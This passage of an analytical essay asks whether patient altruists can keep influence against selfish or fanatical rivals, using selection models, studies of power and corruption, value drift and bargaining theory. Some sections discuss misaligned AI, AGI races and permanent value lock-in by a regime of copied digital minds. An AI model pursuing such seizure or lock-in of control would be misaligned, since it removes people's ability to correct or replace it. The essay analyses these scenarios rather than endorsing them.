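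Crawford thinks it implausible that one fanatical group would keep such a lead permanently. In another of his examples, altruists start with 5 per cent of the population and spread at a constant rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5 per cent each and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. Under the replicator equation, the altruists make up about 95 per cent of the population once each group has had its turn. Altruists can therefore become the majority even if some fanatical group is always spreading faster than they are, provided that no group does so for long.

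By Crawford's own equation, a group that starts at 1 per cent and has a 10 per cent advantage over everyone else needs about 17 steps to reach 5 per cent, not the seven he gives. After seven steps it would have only 2 per cent, and to reach 5 per cent by then it would need an advantage of about 24 per cent. The error does not affect the result about fanatics, but it means that altruists with a modest advantage would take more than twice as long to reach 5 per cent as he suggests, or about 170 years instead of 70 if each step is a decade.

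According to Crawford, fanatical ideologies can spread very quickly in times of fear, and he cites Nazism in the 1930s and Maoism in the 1960s as evidence. These ideologies are often simple and emotionally powerful, and they offer an identity to people who feel alienated. He thinks altruists' message appeals more widely in peaceful times and that they may have better technology, but fanatics could acquire the same technology and would probably hesitate less to use it in radical ways.

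Crawford also allows for differences in how much influence each person has. Altruists may gain more influence per person because they form more accurate beliefs and are more willing to compromise, while fanatics may gain more because they are more willing to seize power and silence opponents.

The market-selection theorems suggest that false beliefs should hurt fanatics only to the extent that they act on those beliefs in ways that can fail. A sect with false beliefs about the afterlife loses nothing in the wheat market if it is right about wheat prices. Nazi Germany, however, acted on false beliefs about its enemies and lost the war.

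### When careful altruists hesitate

Crawford doubts that far-sighted altruists would have more influence than people who care only about the short term. He gives three reasons why these altruists might avoid radical action, meaning action that is extreme, risky or hard to reverse. They are more sensitive to the scale of what could go wrong, they know how little anyone can predict about the consequences, and they realise that they might reject their present values after more thought.

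People with short-term goals have fewer such worries, and their actions can still have very long-lasting effects. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have affected the climate for a long time. Crawford thinks Trump is probably best described as short-termist. Likewise, a ruler who rewrites a constitution to stay in office for another five years may change how the country is governed for the next hundred.

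This argument shows that short-term people can change the future, but not that they can steer it. The ruler does not care about the constitution's effects after he leaves office, so they may help or harm any distant goal. Altruists who kept their resources could still push consistently in one direction and correct some of the damage. Their caution also need not slow their growth, because buying shares and training staff are not radical actions.

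Hesitation does the most harm when a single act can settle the contest permanently. The patient trader in the first example needed 500 years to get ahead by 178 to 1. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that somebody less careful takes permanent control. The chance that the contest is still open after 500 years is then only 8 per cent. A small advantage in patience is worth little if the contest is likely to end before the advantage can compound.

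Crawford adds that altruists might do badly even if nobody opposed them. They could build powerful AI systems that did not share their values, or give those systems values they later regretted. He thinks the future can go badly in many ways and well in only a few, so unopposed altruists trying to make it good would be more likely to fail than unopposed fanatics trying to make it bad. He concludes that we have no principled way to assign a probability to a good future. This is a reason to distrust precise forecasts of which values will win, including those from his own model.

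### Surviving the short run

A more basic objection to the patience argument is that an agent must survive into the distant future to use power then, and what helps it survive this year may conflict with what would make it powerful in a century. If so, selection may remove agents that aim at long-run power before their plans succeed.

Human societies may be an example. A chief controls the whole tribe's resources, so someone who wants lasting power should try to become chief, which often takes ruthlessness. But the tribe exists only because people who lived together and treated one another well were more likely to survive than people who lived alone. On this account, the immediate pressure favoured kindness, and scheming for power became worthwhile only once there were groups of kind people to lead.

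The obvious reply is that a far-sighted agent can understand this argument too, and will secure its survival first. Suppose a foundation could invest everything in forests that earn 7 per cent a year but take decades to sell. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a crisis that ruins anyone without cash. If the foundation keeps a fifth of its money in cash at 1 per cent, it survives every crisis and grows by 5.8 per cent a year, reaching 281 times its original size after a century. Without cash, it would reach 868 times its original size if it survived the century, but its chance of surviving is only 0.6 per cent. A foundation that cares about the next century therefore has a strong reason to hold the cash.

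The reply is weaker for agents that want to use their wealth as well as keep it. Blume and Easley recount Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's result that a firm maximising the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Suppose a firm gains 1 unit in 60 per cent of years and loses 1 in the rest. If it starts with 10 units and never pays anything out, as a pure expander would, it has a 98 per cent chance of never failing. If it pays out everything above a reserve of 10, it is certain to fail eventually, and so is an altruist that gives away everything above a fixed reserve. The altruist can improve its chances by letting its reserve grow along with its gifts, but it will then have less to give in the early years.

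Patience also brings no advantage when agents must use everything they have to survive short-run competition. Imagine two parties with equal budgets that fight an election every year. The bigger spender wins, and the loser has to disband. A party that sets aside a tenth of its budget for the next century will lose to one that spends it all on this year's campaign. The far-sighted party can see this and spend everything too, but then it does no better than a rival that never thinks beyond the next election.

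## Who gains power, and do their aims survive it?

A patient altruist has to gain power in competition with people who may be more ruthless than she is, and still want to help others once she has it. Psychologists have studied both steps, but mostly in students and office workers rather than people pursuing century-long plans, so the results apply to her only indirectly.

### Do selfish people rise?

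The best evidence comes from people's careers. *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) measured the personalities of American undergraduates and business students and, about fourteen years later, how much power the same people held in their organisations. The gap matters because power may itself make people behave badly, and measuring both at once would not show which came first.

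The team ran two such studies and registered its analysis plans in advance. Disagreeableness here means a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. The table shows the difference in power, in standard deviations, associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on each trait, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trait as a student | First study (457 people) | Second study (214 people) |
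|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| Disagreeableness | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15) |

Sociable, assertive students went on to gain more power, and selfish ones did about as well as anyone else. This held for men and women, in large and small organisations, and in workplaces that participants described as harsh and selfish.

In the second study, 540 coworkers also described how the participants behaved. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which on its own would have raised their power by about 0.11 standard deviations. But they were also less generous and caring, which would have lowered it by about 0.16, roughly cancelling the gain.

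This is only mildly good news for compassionate people because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, nasty people reached the top as often as nice ones. The confidence intervals also allow for disagreeable people having a small advantage. If the true figure were 0.14, the top of the range in the first study, the most powerful 1 per cent of people would be about 0.37 standard deviations more disagreeable than average, assuming both traits are normally distributed. The studies measured only how people gain power, so they don't show whether disagreeable people are better at keeping it.

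Competition between groups may change who gains power. Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last* (2011) describes three experiments by Nir Halevy and colleagues, who put people into groups of four and gave each person ten chips, worth $20 in total, to keep or share. Participants then rated one another on prestige, which others grant freely out of admiration, and on dominance, which rests on intimidation. People who kept everything scored lower on prestige but higher on dominance than people who contributed. When groups chose a leader for a task involving only their own group, they preferred someone with prestige. When they had to compete against another group, they preferred someone dominant, and benevolent people were the least likely to be chosen.

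The most generous participants, whose giving helped outsiders as well as their own group, scored lowest on both dominance and prestige. This fits the pessimist's claim that only kindness that benefits the giver survives competition.

If groups behave this way outside the laboratory, rivalry between them could keep compassionate people out of leadership even when most members are compassionate. However, Kellogg Insight gives no effect sizes, and the groups were strangers choosing leaders for a short task, whereas colleagues have years to find out what it is like to work for a bully. A group may also want a leader who is tough on its behalf without wanting a selfish one. *On the Road to Power* (2025) found that people are more willing to grant power to someone who shows benevolence and integrity, but a selfish candidate patient enough to fake these qualities could benefit too.

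In *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016), Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied people who already had power, all 151 senators who served between 1989 and 1998. Trained assistants watched the first minute of 502 speeches and rated each senator for virtues such as courage and humility and vices such as a lack of empathy. According to Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power*, the cues included facial expressions, remarks about compromise, flashy clothes and how often a senator used the word "I". The researchers measured influence by how many colleagues co-sponsored a senator's bills.

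Pacific Standard's *Virtue, Vice, and the U.S. Senate* reports that neither virtue nor vice made a difference to senators' influence before they took on leadership roles. After becoming committee chairs, the most virtuous senators gained about one extra co-sponsor per bill, while those who showed signs of psychopathy gained nothing or lost influence.

One minute of a formal speech is weak evidence of character, because a senator who seems modest on camera may be ruthless in private. Everyone in the sample had also already won an election, so the study cannot show whether virtue helps people reach the Senate. It suggests that people who seem kind can use power effectively in a body where they need their colleagues' votes, much as the models of repeated cooperation would predict.

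### Does power change how people behave?

Powerful people might behave badly because power changed them or because people who behave badly seek power. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to assign power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015).

In the first experiment, 162 of 478 Swiss business students were randomly made leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would be paid. A leader could leave the payments alone, give up 10 points to increase a follower's pay, or take 50 extra points and reduce the followers' total pay by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that made the group poorer.

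| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Their second experiment comes closer to the patient altruist's problem because it compared people's actions with what they had said. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the option that made the group poorer. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders to make fifteen decisions each, and gave 72 of them, chosen at random, more followers and later the more tempting fourth option. Among the leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 47 per cent of those with little power never took it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power.

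People who scored high on a test of honesty took the money less often at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone.

These results show that leaders' conduct changed, but their aims may have stayed the same. If harming followers feels as bad to a leader as losing 100 points, she will refuse to do it for 50 points and agree to do it for 150, even if her feelings haven't changed. Extra followers also spread the harm. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but each of three followers lost only 20, which some people may find easier to excuse. A patient altruist should worry in either case, since she needs to know whether she will help when the time comes. Even among leaders with little power, more than half broke their own rule.

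Other researchers have tested whether power changes people. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that it makes them more narcissistic, and in particular more likely to feel entitled to exploit others. In their experiment, described in the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers told all 206 participants that they had the best leadership score, but told only half that they would be the boss in a group task. Power increased the exploitative part of narcissism among people with high testosterone. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, an article from the Chinese business school CEIBS, summarises another experiment, whose researchers concluded that power also corrupts how people reason about moral questions.

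### How well these findings hold up

Many older studies asked people to remember having power, or showed them words connected with it, rather than giving them any, and then observed how they behaved. Bendahan and colleagues cite one of the best known, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), as evidence that powerful people are worse at seeing other people's points of view. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications in psychology, lists one attempt to repeat it, which failed. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* suggests a reason for such failures. In the first two of its three preregistered studies, the usual methods did not make people feel more powerful.

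The broadest summary is a Chinese meta-analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), which combined 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. "State power" here means a temporary sense of power, not the power of governments. On average, giving people this sense of power had no significant effect on how much they helped others. The 29 results from experiments that put people into roles with more or less power also showed no significant effect on average (−0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.15).

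But the average combines very different results. When other people could see what participants did, those who felt powerful were more helpful, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, they were less helpful, by 0.37, though that interval just includes zero. If this pattern is real, power made people kinder mainly when kindness could improve their reputation. The pooled figures need some caution, because only 23 of the 106 results were clearly public or clearly private, and some signs in the paper's list of results may be wrong. The list gives several negative effects with intervals wholly above zero (one is −0.88, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14).

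More recently, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence. Their paper, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, distinguishes power (control over others) from status (respect from others). In experiments with 824 people, participants in powerful roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help someone even if it hurt their own reputation. In another study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous game, while those who felt they had more status gave less. The second result is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if power made people kind only for show.

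*Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. If this holds generally, some of the dishonesty that power seems to cause was there beforehand, because dominant people are more likely both to seek power and to cheat.

Together, the experiments make it plausible that power leads some people to exploit others when it also gives them more to gain, but they do not support a general law that power corrupts. They lasted minutes or hours, so they cannot measure how fast someone's aims change over decades in office.

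### Why aims might change over a longer time

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested an evolutionary reason to expect corruption. Among our ancestors, a chief who took many wives and gave his own children more of the meat would have left more descendants. But nobody would support a candidate who announced such a plan, and people are not perfect liars. Selection could therefore have favoured young rebels who sincerely believe that the old chief is corrupt and that they would rule for everyone's good. Once they win, they enjoy power and come to believe they deserve its rewards, although they never planned to abuse it.

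This would be bad for the patient altruist. Her sincerity today would be no evidence of what she will do later, and the danger would be greatest when her plan succeeds. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the story needs adjusting, because hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop anyone rising far above the rest, which leaves few chiefs for selection to act on. He also thought that people can resist the temptation, as George Washington did when he turned down the chance to become king. But he thought someone who has resisted it should look for ways to avoid seizing power, rather than conclude that she can now be trusted with it.

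The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that an organisation's aims can change even if nobody in it is corrupt. His main example was Germany's Social Democrats. He chose socialist parties because their commitment to equality should have made them the least likely to be run by a few people at the top. But a party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot decide everything at mass meetings, so it hires full-time officials. These officials learn how to run campaigns, control the party's newspapers and funds, and become hard to replace. Because their salaries and standing depend on the party, they begin to put its survival ahead of its aims and avoid anything that might get it banned or split, including the radical action it was founded to take.

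Michels called this an iron law, which is too strong. In the 1950s, Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union whose two internal parties had competed for decades and regularly voted each other out. An organisation that outlives its purpose can also find another good one. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio. To survive after a vaccine arrived in 1955, it turned to birth defects, so it kept helping people, though not the people its first donors had in mind.

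Hiring can also dilute an organisation's aims, as Christiano conceded about foundations, and growth makes this worse. If ten founders who share an aim hire ninety people from a population in which one person in five shares it, 28 of the hundred staff will care about the original purpose. If careful interviews raise the proportion among new hires to four in five, 82 will, but the foundation will have to turn away many able people.

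Bad leadership can also change what other people accept. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025) reports an experiment in which one member of each community could punish the others. Some of these members forced others to contribute more while contributing little themselves. People randomly exposed to this behaviour judged it less inappropriate than people who were not exposed. Someone who rises to lead an organisation with such leaders may therefore start with lower standards than its founders had.

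### What drift costs a patient altruist

Value drift can be added to the example in which a patient altruist starts with 100 units and earns 5 per cent a year. Let *d* be the chance that she loses her aims in any given year, and assume for now that once this happens her money does no good at all by her original standards. The amount she can expect to have available for those aims after *t* years is

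100 × (1.05 × (1 − d))ᵗ

Waiting another year is worthwhile only if 1.05 × (1 − *d*) is greater than 1, so *d* must be below 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent.

| Yearly chance of losing her aims | Chance of keeping them for 100 years | Expected units after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 13,150 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 7,966 |
| 1% | 37% | 4,813 |
| 2% | 13% | 1,744 |
| 3% | 5% | 625 |
| 4.8% | 0.8% | About 100 |
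| 6% | 0.2% | 27 |

At 2 per cent, waiting still does about seventeen times as much good on average as giving away her 100 units today. But she has a 13 per cent chance of ending up with 13,150 units and an 87 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. An altruist should accept that gamble if she cares only about the average, but not if she wants to be fairly sure of helping somebody.

Whether she does better than the short-term helper depends on whether the helper's aims drift too. If they never change, the helper's gifts total 3,137 units, compared with her 1,744, and she does better only if her own drift is below about 1.4 per cent a year. If the helper's aims also drift at 2 per cent, the helper's gifts average only about 580 units, and she does three times as much good. So it matters a lot whether giving regularly keeps people's aims from drifting. It seems plausible that someone who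 meets the people she helps every year will go on caring about them, and that someone who spends decades among investors will stop caring about the people she meant to help.

Drift also weakens the claim that patient altruists can keep up with their rivals under selection. With drift of 2 per cent a year, the resources that still serve altruistic aims grow at 2.9 per cent on average, compared with 3 per cent for the short-term helper's resources and 5 per cent for those of a rival whose aims never change. A large group of drifting altruists would therefore fall behind that rival about as fast as the helper does, without having helped anyone in the meantime.

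Selfish aims can drift too. A dynasty-builder's great-grandchildren may give the family fortune to hospitals. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of altruistic wealth passes to selfish aims and 1 per cent of selfish wealth passes to altruistic ones, while all of it grows at the same rate. The altruistic share then moves towards one-third wherever it begins. After a century, a share that started at 90 per cent has fallen to 36 per cent, and one that started at 10 per cent has risen to 32 per cent. In a world like this, the aims of those who first gain power hardly matter in the long run. The long-run share depends on how often people change in each direction, and a compassionate person might do more good by influencing that than by building up a fortune.

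Assuming that money becomes worthless once its holders' aims drift may also be too harsh. If her successors' aims are half as good as hers by her own standards, the expected value at 2 per cent drift rises from 1,744 to about 7,450 units. Drift therefore reduces expected value least for altruists who, like Christiano, can accept much of what later generations want.

If power does corrupt, the risk of drift will grow with her wealth, so at some point she has a reason to stop waiting. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 per cent until she has about 1,000 units, and 6 per cent from then on. She reaches that level after 47 years, when the expected amount still serving her aims is about 620 units. If she waits until year 100, that amount falls to about 310. She should give the money away when the yearly risk passes 4.8 per cent, even if her rivals are still competing and growing.

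### Copying goals without error

Christiano and Shulman expected machines to avoid most of this, because a digital agent can copy itself and check the copies instead of hiring strangers or raising children.

A calculation illustrates how reliable such copying could be. Suppose there are seven copies of a goal, each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error per year, and the copies correct themselves by majority vote once a year. A wrong bit survives only if at least four copies fail in the same place in the same year, which has a chance of about 35 × 10⁻²⁴ for each bit each year. For a goal that takes a billion bits to write down, the chance of even one lasting error in ten billion years is about one in 3,000. This holds only if the copies fail independently, and a flaw in the checking software could corrupt all seven at once.

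Even a perfectly copied text may not preserve what its writers wanted, because somebody has to apply it. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that racial segregation was compatible with those words, and in 1954 it held that segregated schools were not, though the wording had not changed. Similarly, if an instruction to make people happy was written before anyone had built a digital mind, whoever applies it later must decide whether such minds count as people.

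A digital agent could deal with this by keeping an exact copy of the mind that first wrote the goal and waking it whenever a hard case came up. But to understand the case, the old mind might have to learn about a world millions of years more advanced, and what it learned might change its judgement. If it refused to learn, its more capable successors could mislead it. Accurate copying would also permanently preserve any mistakes an altruist made when writing down her values.

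### Is value lock-in feasible?

If goals can last, a group that gains enough power might make its values permanent. Past rulers could not do this, partly because they died. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius had a reputation for wisdom, but his son Commodus succeeded him and ruled disastrously. Past rulers also depended, like Millidge's pharaoh, on subordinates with aims of their own. A government run by copies of one digital mind would have neither problem, so neither Michels's officials nor Christiano's new hires could change its aims. If it had also disarmed or absorbed every rival, nobody outside could replace it.

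The main obstacle to holding power permanently is the extremely low failure rate it requires. A regime with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of losing power would be more stable than almost any government in history, yet it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. Defenders of lock-in can reply that the risk could fall over time, since a regime that survives its first centuries may have found and removed most of the dangers.

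Identical copies share any weakness, such as an argument they cannot resist or a fault that an attacker can exploit. Blight devastated Ireland's potatoes in the 1840s partly because farmers had planted so much of a single susceptible variety. A regime could protect itself by using several kinds of mind, but these might come to disagree about its goals. And as long as any rival survives, a regime that refuses to change may lose to one that adapts. Lock-in is therefore much easier for a single power that controls everything than for one competitor among many.

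If lock-in is feasible, it favours whoever holds power when it becomes possible, whether or not they are compassionate. Compassionate agents may be slower to use it because they know their values could be mistaken. Suppose an altruist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would still endorse her present values after long reflection. She could lock them in today, or first spend fifty years reflecting, which would raise her chance of locking in values she would endorse to 90 per cent. If the yearly risk that someone less careful seizes control in the meantime is 0.5 per cent, waiting gives her a 70 per cent chance of a future she would endorse, so she should wait. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, that chance falls to 54 per cent, and she does better by locking in values she has not finished examining.

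## Can rivals agree to limit the contest?

An altruist who fears that someone careless will seize control may lock in values she has not finished examining. If she and her rivals could agree that nobody would seize control, she could take her time. An agreement would also save what they would otherwise use up competing. This matters even to an altruist who can keep her share, because if the contest ruins the world, her share will contain little she can use to help anyone.

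The standard account of agreements between rivals to limit a contest comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states with rational leaders ever fight, since both sides would be better off reaching the same settlement without fighting.

Suppose two equally strong rivals both want 100 units of territory, and fighting would destroy 30 of them. The winner takes the remaining 70, so each side can expect 35. Any split that gives each side between 35 and 65 therefore suits both at least as well as a fight. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If one side has a chance *p* of winning, its share can lie anywhere from

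70p to 70p + 30

A side with a 90 per cent chance of winning will accept no less than 63, and its weaker rival no less than 7. Differences in strength shift the range of acceptable deals but do not narrow it, because its width equals the amount that fighting would destroy. The range is wider if the rivals dislike risk. They can reach a deal without being kind, as long as both dislike waste.

### Why rivals fight anyway

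The bargaining range can disappear if the rivals disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each demands 70, which they cannot both have. With these numbers, no split satisfies both once each thinks its chance of winning is above about 71 per cent.

Rational rivals could compare what they know and agree on who would probably win, but each has a reason to bluff or keep secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Fearon explains that the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and that revealing their plans might have ruined Japan's chances.

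A side may also risk a fight knowingly. Suppose an agent can make one final demand for a share of 100 units but does not know how much her equally strong rival fears fighting. A tough rival will accept as little as 35 units, and a fearful one as little as 20. She can safely demand 65. If she demands 80, a fearful rival will agree, but a tough one will fight, and fighting gets her 35 on average. Demanding 80 is the better gamble if she thinks the chance that her rival is fearful is more than two-thirds, so she may rationally accept almost a one-in-three risk of war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

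Fearon's other main explanation is that rivals may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose two equal rivals must divide 100 units now and 900 in ten years. A fight at either time destroys 30 units and gives the winner everything left. One rival is growing faster, and in ten years it will have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

If the slower rival fights now, it can expect half of 970 units, or 485. If it waits, the faster rival could give it all 100 units available today, but will later leave it at most 117 of the remaining 900, because by then the faster rival can expect 783 from fighting. The slower rival would therefore get at most 217 by waiting, so it attacks. Both would have preferred to split the full 1,000 equally, but the faster rival cannot commit to honoring that deal once it is stronger.

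A patient altruist who outgrows her neighbours gives them a reason to attack while they still can, even if she plans to help them later. Fearon points out that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. For the altruist, that would mean sharing part of her capital earlier than she had planned.

A first-strike advantage can also make promises worthless. If the side that strikes first wins 80 per cent of the time, each side needs at least 56 of the 100 units to prefer peace, so no division satisfies both. Repeated dealings cannot solve this problem as they solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a side that has been wiped out cannot retaliate. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often rules out peace altogether. He thought it more likely to narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other problems worse.

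Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Rivals could toss a coin for the throne, which would give each an expected 50 units instead of the 35 they could expect from fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the loser of a coin toss gets nothing and could still expect 35 by fighting, so the lottery works only if something binds the loser to the result. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war.

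Technology could reduce some of these obstacles. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that states might one day demonstrate their strength without giving away their plans by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader is. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts possible. The parties would still have to agree on who builds and controls the systems that enforce those contracts.

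### Trade between different values

The rivals Fearon describes want the same territory for much the same reasons. When rivals want different things, a deal can benefit them beyond saving the resources they would have spent fighting.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined a future in which deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if that means removing most habitats. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything. If each side has an even chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, its expected value is 50.

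They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals but keep some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. Each side might value this deal at 60 per cent of a total victory, and would be certain to get it.

When the sides are unequal, the stronger one gets more from a compromise. Tomasik gave the ecologists an 80 per cent chance of winning and applied the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. With his assumptions about which deals are possible, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. An altruist therefore still has a reason to seek power when compromise is possible, because her share depends on how well she could have done without a deal. Tomasik did not want the movement against wild-animal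 suffering to accept a poor deal while it was small, because he expected it to grow.

Some pairs of values leave little to trade. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and neither minds risk, a deal only saves them the losses from fighting. Tomasik also described an agent with increasing returns, such as one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. In the example with 100 units, it values an even chance of winning the 70 units left after a fight at half of 70², or 2,450. It values a guaranteed 50 units at 50², or 2,500, so it would only just accept an equal split. If fighting destroyed 20 units instead of 30, the fight would be worth 3,200 and it would refuse. Two such agents would do best to toss a coin for all 100 units, which is worth 5,000 to each, if they could trust each other to honour the result.

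Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers what such trades could achieve across many galaxies. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant society that filled the Milky Way, while a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible. If the minority took all the other galaxies, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share resources. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build one society whose members had a great deal of both.

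Forethought is less hopeful about trade between groups that always want more resources and do not care how soon they get them. The use of resources that one group thinks best is likely to be nearly worthless to another. Similar values can even make trade harder. For example, worshippers of two different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

It therefore matters how many of the people with unlimited wants are altruists. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common in this group as in the whole population. If 1 per cent of people were altruists of this kind, they would make up about 10 per cent of those competing for distant galaxies. The essay also reports that its arguments led the philosopher William MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent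 of what it could be to 5 to 10 per cent. Both estimates are personal judgements, but they suggest that even someone who takes trade seriously may expect most of the possible value to be lost.

Threats are one reason for caution. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover pays. If rivals spent 2 per cent of all resources on carrying out such threats, and each unit spent on cruelty outweighed 50 units spent on happiness, the cruelty would cancel out all the good done with the other 98 per cent. Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices.

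Trade also needs enough parties with different values. If only a few people hold power, the best values may have no one to bargain for them, and a majority may ban something that a minority values highly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives another reason to spread power widely, since many people who each care a little about a good cause can gain by funding it together. Suppose each of 100 people has 1 unit and values a unit spent on fighting poverty at 5 per cent of a unit spent on themselves. No one will give alone, but if they all agree to give, each loses 1 unit and gains something worth 5.

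*Convergence and Compromise* also argues against seeking power for oneself. Someone with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime. Under the essay's assumptions, this would add about a millionth of the value the future would have if she controlled everything. If people, aliens and AI systems would mostly come to agree about what is good, she could probably do more good by slightly improving humanity's chances of survival or of a better future. If they would never agree, the case for seeking power is stronger.

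### Competition or collective choice

Separate bargains may not be enough if everyone left outside them keeps competing. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

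Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could forbid practices that bring an advantage but do harm in the long run. Without one, states might coordinate strongly enough to restrain one another. If they could not, a large advantage for defenders might let each community ignore the competition and live as it liked.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a world government, a 50 per cent chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50 per cent chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 12.5 per cent. If the three chances are equal, each must be about 79 per cent or more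 to bring this minimum below 1 per cent. Assadi gives no estimates of his own. A world government might also collapse or fail to control competition. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

Small groups can coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves, which must have been easier because a fisher would notice someone else in his spot.

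Distant galaxies would be much harder to watch. Tomasik calculated that if representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster met at its centre, travelling as signals at the speed of light, each round of talks would take about 110 million years. Even then, nobody could easily check whether distant regions had kept their promises.

He concluded that the best time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. The parties could take separate regions, or they could load every probe with the same compromise instructions, so that nobody could gain by settling more than their fair share. Either plan requires the probes to keep their goals for billions of years. Shulman thought error-correcting codes could achieve this, but Tomasik considered it very tricky for machines that learn and change.

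### Bargaining with a pure expander

Carlsmith thinks coordination can prevent much of the waste of competition, but not when the rival is a pure expander, which doesn't want to save the resources. Fearon similarly says that war is wasteful unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake.

Whether this rules out every bargain depends on how the expander values what a fight would destroy. In the example with 100 units and equal chances, the expander expects 35 units of territory from fighting, plus whatever value it places on the 30 units the fight would destroy. The altruist also expects 35 units from fighting, so she can offer the expander at most 65.

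| How the expander sees the 30 burned units | Least it will accept | Shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|
| As a loss | 35 | 35 to 65 |
| As no loss if it burned them itself, which it did with half | 50 | 50 to 65 |
| As no loss, whoever burned them | 65 | Only 65 |
| As one and a half times as good as territory | 80 | None |

An expander that wants territory would therefore accept a guaranteed share, because fighting destroys some of what it wants. If it minds losing the resources the altruist burns but not those it burns itself, it will still settle, but for at least half. If it doesn't count resources burned by either side as a loss, it gains nothing by settling, and the altruist has to give up everything she would gain from peace. If it prefers burning resources in a fight to holding territory, it will refuse any offer that leaves her no worse off than fighting.

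Carlsmith's claim is therefore too strong if it covers every agreement about who gets what, but more convincing about agreements to slow down. An expander that accepts a border will still burn through all the resources on its side. The altruist may consider this a terrible waste and still prefer it to a war that would leave her with less.

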